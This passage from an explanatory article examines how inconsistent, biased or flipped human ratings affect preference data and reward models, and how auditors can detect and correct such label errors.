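The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause, attributing 25 to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. They attributed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk to having no real opinion. They report that the type of content strongly predicted the cause, but they had used the type of content to help choose the cause, so this pattern is not independent evidence. Raters in PRISM also see several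 answers together, so the same greeting might score lower beside a better one.

In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of scores came from 100 people and only seven pairs of prompts. A single researcher judged three of the prompt pairs equivalent, and on these, 16.7% of raters' score pairs differed by more than 30 points. The figure was 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0, but 5% for two harmless questions about executives' education. On average, raters scored one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other, so they may have seen a real difference between them.

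In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly worse. Raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. In 106 cases, they scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. Those 106 still count towards the 240 "inconsistent" pairs in the table, which makes the headline rate of 35.7% much too high.

### Inconsistency and harm ratings

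The paper's best-known results use a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores in that theme by the variance expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. They treat a low ratio as a sign of stable opinions.

The half of raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other half. Across raters, the ratio and the average harm score correlated at −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes ratings more lenient.

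Another possible explanation is that the supposedly inconsistent raters read more carefully and noticed large differences in harm between prompts on the same theme. Suppose one prompt asks how to protect children from grooming and another asks how to groom them. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 will tend to have a high ratio, while one who scores them 90 and 95 will tend to have a low ratio and a higher average.

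Filtering also shifts average ratings by less than the paper reports. The 13-point shift it attributes to filtering is the gap between the averages of the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points.

To find out how often filtering reverses the majority's verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from raters with low ratios, and 11 changed when they drew only from raters with high ratios. The researchers report that 18.6% of verdicts were reversed, but they don't explain how they got that figure from these counts. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11%, and the two counts together would be 18.7%. Removing a random half of the raters might also change some verdicts, but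 the researchers don't report that comparison.

The researchers found no clear effect of age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion or several psychological measures on the ratio. One reason is that only about 11% of the variation in the ratio was between raters, while about half was between themes. A rule that excludes "inconsistent people" would therefore remove many raters whose ratios are high on some themes and ordinary on others.

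Real repeats would be a better test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Repeating 5% in a project with 10,000 labels would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Under Liu and colleagues' model, with $\delta$ at 0.1, it takes about 12 repeats to detect someone who flips a coin on every item, so 15 to 20 is enough. It is far too few to detect someone who does so on a fifth of the items.

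### Testing the assumptions with a small checked sample

Low self-consistency puts a limit on accuracy. If a rater gives a repeated two-choice item the same label with probability $a$, and doesn't remember the first label, then

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

A rater who gives the same label 68% of the time when rating items again can be at most 80% accurate. Self-consistency sets no corresponding minimum on accuracy, so high self-consistency is evidence of predictive validity only if the raters' errors are mostly random.

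Agreement can stand in for predictive validity only if most raters are better than chance, their errors are independent, and they are trying to judge the same thing. If a minority of raters hold different values, Dawid and Skene's method will score them as inaccurate.

An auditor can test whether errors are independent by having specialists label a modest random sample. Among 100 of the posts that T, U and V labelled, about 40 would be harmful, and U and V would each miss about 20 of those. If their errors were independent, about ten posts would be missed by both, but the specialists would find that U and V missed the same 20.

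Adding the specialists' answers to the data and running the method again may not be enough to correct the other labels. Suppose the specialists check 20 of the 200 disputed posts and find that T was right about every one. If the auditor fixes those 20 labels and restarts Dawid and Skene's method from the majority vote, each of the other 180 posts still gets only about a 1% chance of being harmful. This is because the method still assumes that U and V make independent mistakes, so it counts their agreement as overwhelming evidence that a post is harmless.

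It is safer to estimate each rater's error rates from the random checked sample alone, then use those rates to interpret the remaining labels. Wullschleger and colleagues describe an earlier method by Khattak and colleagues that follows this order. In the example, the sample would show that U and V miss half of all harmful posts and that T makes no mistakes, so T's label would decide the disputed posts.

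The auditor can use the same sample to test whether self-consistency predicts accuracy in a particular project. If the raters who most often give the same answer to a repeated item are also the most accurate on the checked items, the auditor can use self-consistency to decide whom to check next. The auditor has to make this comparison separately for each kind of content.

The checks must also include items on which everyone agrees, in case the raters share a mistake. If specialists check 100 random unanimous items and find no mistakes, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of unanimous labels are wrong. In a project with 10,000 unanimous items, nearly 300 labels could still be wrong, and they could all concern the same subject.

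## What to do with labels that predict poorly

The right fix for labels that predict the truth poorly depends on the cause. Rater K judged as well as J but needed more evidence before flagging, so training K to recognise harm would not help. If nearly every rater misses dangerous advice because it is politely worded, hiring new raters will not help either.

| What the audit finds | Repair |
|---|---|
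| Normal skill, but an unusual threshold or use of the scale | Recalibrate the labels, or ask the rater to move the threshold |
| Low skill compared with others on the same items | Give the labels less weight, and train the rater or assign other work |
| Raters who are answering different questions | Rewrite the instructions and label a sample again |
| Mistakes that most raters share on one kind of content | Use experts, fact-checking tools or assisted review |

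### Recalibrating scores

When scoring answers in the PRISM dataset, some people used the whole scale from 0 to 100, while others bunched their scores together. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 raters to predict their scores from a reward model's, then shrank each line towards the average. The typical prediction error was 23.3 points, down from 25.5 with one line for everybody. Most of the gain came from learning how generous each rater was, and that part of the gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores.

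These lines predict a rater's labels, which may be wrong. An auditor can correct labels towards the truth by applying the same shrinkage to lines fitted on checked items.

### A reliability parameter for each rater

Developers can reduce a weak rater's influence by adding a parameter $\beta_j$ to the Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun give the usual form:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ prefers } y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_j(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

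With $\beta_j = 1$ this is the ordinary model. A higher value means the rater's choices follow the rewards more closely, zero means random choices, and a negative value means the rater tends to pick the worse answer.

Training moves the estimated score gap between two answers in proportion to $\beta_j(y - P)$, where $y$ is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first answer currently scores one point higher, and each label moves the gap by $0.1\,\beta_j(y - P)$.

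| $\beta_j$ | Expected chance of preferring the first answer | Change in gap if the rater prefers the first | Change in gap if the rater prefers the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | +0.024 | −0.176 |
| 1 | 73% | +0.027 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | 55% | +0.009 | −0.011 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 27% | −0.073 | +0.027 |

A surprising label from a reliable rater changes the estimated gap between two answers most. A label from a rater with a $\beta_j$ of 0.2 hardly changes it, whichever answer the rater chooses, and a negative $\beta_j$ turns a vote for the first answer into evidence for the second. On a close pair, the information in a label is proportional to $\beta_j^2$, so one label from a rater with a $\beta_j$ of 1 gives as much information as 25 from a rater with 0.2. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that use such calculations to choose the next comparison and the person to ask. They also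 note that one number per rater is too coarse for someone like M, who judged insults well and medical advice poorly. Newer models let $\beta_j$ vary with the kind of content.

When the developer has to learn $\beta_j$ from the labels, the ambiguity in Dawid and Skene's method returns, because reversing the sign of every $\beta_j$ and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated raters with a method that starts by trusting everyone equally. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs when three raters were reliable and one consistently preferred the worse option, but never when one was reliable and three were reversed.

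Real raters are seldom so consistently wrong, but if most of them share a mistake, the method will rate the few who avoid it as unreliable, as Dawid and Skene's method did with rater T. A small set of checked items can show which direction is correct. A developer who finds a negative $\beta_j$ should also ask the rater about it before inverting any labels, because the rater may have read the scale backwards.

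### Allowing for what raters know

A developer may underestimate how much people value correctness if raters can't recognise errors. Suppose a correct answer deserves a reward two points higher than an incorrect one, but raters notice the error only 30% of the time and otherwise choose at random. They will prefer the correct answer 61% of the time, and the ordinary model will estimate a reward gap of less than half a point.

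*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposed adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's feedback should match their true preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual correctness than existing methods did. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of what raters know. In the example, a developer who thought that raters notice half of all errors would estimate a gap of one point instead of two. An audit against a criterion can measure the share of errors that raters notice. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* models what evaluators believe an AI system has done, and examines when their feedback remains ambiguous even with those beliefs modeled.

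### Estimating which labels are wrong

Other methods estimate whether each individual label is correct. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine a rater's reliability $\eta$ with the probability $p$ that the model in training gives to the rater's choice. The chance that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\eta}{p\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

If the model gives the rater's choice a 20% chance, the label is 69% likely to be correct when the rater's reliability is 90%, but only 27% likely when it is 60%. In the second case, training pushes the model mostly towards the answer the rater rejected. The method then sets each rater's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels, and repeats.

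The method raised win rates by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where an AI judge compares answers. But it assumes that every pair has one true preference, and it relies partly on the model's existing estimate of which answer is better. If the model gave the correct choice only a 5% chance of being right, a rater with 90% reliability who picked it would still appear to have made a mistake. A rater's reliability score is also a model's estimate, not an independent measure of accuracy, as *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotions, notes about its own scores.

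Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the chance of a wrong label depend on the item. If $p$ is the true probability of a preference and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the label flips, the observed probability is

$$(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$$

A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon$ from the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model scores them. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a label to which the model assigns an 80% probability has 71% of its usual influence, and one to which it assigns a 20% probability has 38%. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 the label has no influence, and above 0.5 the method reverses the label's influence.

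Xu and colleagues prove that this correction recovers the right preferences if the flip rates are known, and that it can learn the flip rates if the preferences are known, but a developer normally knows neither. The regression also uses the size of the difference in length but not which answer is longer. It can detect that raters make more mistakes on pairs of very different lengths, but it can't detect a bias towards the longer answer, which is the kind of systematic error that averaging does not remove.

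### Instructions, training and assistance

Raters who understand a question differently need clearer instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on questions about images, found that raters disagreed about answers that were inadequate but not strictly wrong, such as "this is a photo of a person" when the request was for a long description. It spelled out which visual, reasoning and knowledge errors counted as major. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for other unclear items among those on which many raters contradict themselves. New instructions can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, so whoever revises them should check a fresh sample of labels against the criterion.

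Evidence that training improves raters' skill is often weak. In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024), five students labelled 20 items before training, and their majority verdict was right 81% of the time. After training, their individual accuracy averaged 90% on 100 other items. The second set may have been easier, and 20 items are too few to measure accuracy before training precisely.

When most people misjudge a kind of content, raters need information they don't have. On knowledge and mathematics questions, *Multimodal RewardBench* gave its raters an answer known to reach the correct result. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working without fact-checking tools produced worse preference data than people and language models working together, especially on objective tasks. Assistance can also mislead raters. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted more answers after reading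 arguments for them. A team should therefore test assisted raters on items where the assistant is wrong.

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable comparisons of answers. They concluded that developers gain more by improving the example answers a model learns to imitate than by training it further on those comparisons.

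### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how much wrong labels harm reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs from HH-RLHF. Wu trained models of two sizes on 160,800 pairs and tested them on 8,552 others with unaltered labels. Swapping 16.3% of the training labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Halving the larger model's gap took 32.6%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, barely changed at first. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

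| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the verdict differed from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

In the first row, about 6% of the verdicts became wrong and 5% became right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

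Random label errors can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing which answer scores higher. If people prefer one answer by 60 to 40 and a quarter of the labels are swapped at random, the data will show 55 to 45, and the estimated gap will fall from 0.41 to 0.20. The size of the gap matters in the last stage of training, which multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{\text{gap}/\lambda}$. At a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 0.1, that factor falls from 58 to 7. The developer could weaken the penalty to compensate, but this would also amplify the effect of any errors in the scores.

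Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean model. Picking with the clean model raised the score by 0.335, while picking with a model trained on half-swapped labels did no better than chance. That model's own scores for its picks still rose with the number of answers, as happens with any model that selects the answers it scores highest, so the picks would have seemed to improve steadily to a developer who watched only those scores.

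Swapping 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when the swapped pairs were the closest ones, but left it largely intact when they were the clearest. This was the most surprising result, since a wrong label on a near-tie should have little effect on what the model learns. The paper doesn't explain how the pairs were sorted, and the finding needs replication before a team uses it to decide which labels to check.

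### Judging whether a repair worked

A repair can help without changing pairwise accuracy. Raj's recalibration left it at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a rater's scores doesn't change their order. The gain shows up only in measures that depend on the size of the scores, such as prediction error.

Accuracy can fall after a good repair if the test labels contain the same mistakes as the original training labels. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one in 20% of pairs. A model that copies them perfectly scores 100% on their test labels, while a model that always prefers the correct answer scores 80%, so a developer who relied on these scores would discard the better model. Test items therefore need labels from an independent criterion, and the auditor should report results separately for the content the repair was meant to fix.

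The test set also has to be large enough. With 1,000 pairs and verdicts changing on 11% of them, chance often produces a difference of a point in accuracy, which would hide the effect of swapping a tenth of the labels. Comparing two models on the same pairs with McNemar's test is more sensitive. It detected the damage in 64% of Wu's comparisons with 10% of labels swapped, and in all of them with 20% or more swapped. The comparison needs a model trained on clean labels, so a developer should keep a set of checked labels. A stronger correlation between scores and irrelevant features can also be a warning. The correlation with answer length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

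### Should weak raters be removed?

Some researchers want to remove weak labels because these labels damage training. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on cleaned preference data outperformed models trained on the original data. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which flipping 10% more labels cut a model's win rate by 30%.

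Others argue that unusual labels can reflect the knowledge of the people a text affects. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked 828 Americans whether posts would be toxic to the group each post mentioned. Three members of that group and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 posts, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of them. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic. Suvarna and colleagues treated the members' ratings as correct and did not check them against any outcome.

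The 27.5% is weak evidence that members and outsiders see some posts differently. Agreement between individual raters averaged about 0.36, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.63. If the scores follow a bell curve, two panels of three drawn from the same population would disagree on about 27% of posts by chance. The consistent differences in direction are better evidence that the two groups see some posts differently.

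When a criterion exists, an auditor can test whether a rater's labels are worth keeping. Rater B was right less often than someone who flagged nothing would have been, yet B's labels are useful when combined with A's. If their errors are independent, an item that A flags is 89% likely to be harmful if B also flags it and 46% likely if B passes it. Deleting B's labels would lose this information, but giving them the same weight as A's would also be a mistake. It may still make sense to stop paying B if the same money would buy better labels.

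Without a criterion to check ratings against, removing raters because they disagree with the majority amounts to choosing whose views count. *ModelCitizens* falls between having a criterion and having none, because it asks raters to predict how a group would react to a post. Ratings by other members of the group can check that prediction, and an outsider who predicts them well is as useful as a member who does. If the question were whether a platform should allow the post, neither members' nor outsiders' ratings could serve as the truth.

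*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a model meant to remove careless labels while keeping disagreements between groups. It estimates a separate correct label for each group and scores raters against their own group's label. In simulations, its estimates of rater competence correlated with true competence at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a standard model that assumes one correct label. But the simulated data fit the model's assumption that members of a group disagree only through carelessness. In a real project, the model would treat a careful rater who disagrees with their own group as careless.

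### How raters respond to being scored

A check works only if raters treat it like any other item. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out that questions such as "What is the third word on this page?" are easy to tell from real work, so a person can pass them and still do the task badly. Realistic checks also become less effective when raters see them repeatedly. If each batch contains five checks drawn at random from a pool of 50, a rater will already have seen about 65% of the checks in the eleventh batch. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes workers flagging repeated checks. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) created 11,290 different checks to prevent memorising.

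Bonuses for passing quality checks can give raters a reason to game them. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite evidence that bonuses tied to golden questions improve accuracy, but also that raters can collude to defeat such checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two kinds of bonus in theory. If pay rises steadily with measured quality, going from 100 to 400 monitored items cuts the developer's loss from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter of its original size. If raters instead get a single bonus for passing a mark, the loss falls to a bit under half. But a rater paid for self-consistency could earn either bonus by always choosing the longer answer.

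If pay or continued work depends on agreement with others, raters have a reason to guess the popular answer instead of giving their own. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found three datasets whose creators had excluded people for disagreeing with fellow raters. Checks written by researchers can have a similar effect on contested topics. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, required raters to score at least 80% on 50 check posts the researchers wrote. This rule is reasonable if the posts have clear answers under the written guidelines, but otherwise it selects people who read the guidelines as the researchers do.

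Some flagged workers will have done nothing wrong. A careful person who misses 5% of checks has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten checks, but only a 9% chance of failing two or more. Someone answering ten yes-or-no checks at random fails two or more 99% of the time, so allowing one mistake protects most careful workers and lets almost no random clickers through. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) acknowledges that its checks may have been too sensitive, and calculates that requiring more than one failure would have reduced the share of people flagged to 4.6%, or 26 of 564. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* judged workers on their last 30 checks instead of on a single mistake.

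A false flag can also count against a worker on other projects. *Who Should Set the Standards?* recruited only people with the highest quality rating on their labelling platform. Workers should therefore be able to see the items they failed and challenge the answers, and someone who doesn't know which answer the worker chose should review the dispute. Asking workers to defend their labels from memory is a poor substitute. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of answers and then explained their choices. Four times each, they were shown the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to point out the switch 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.
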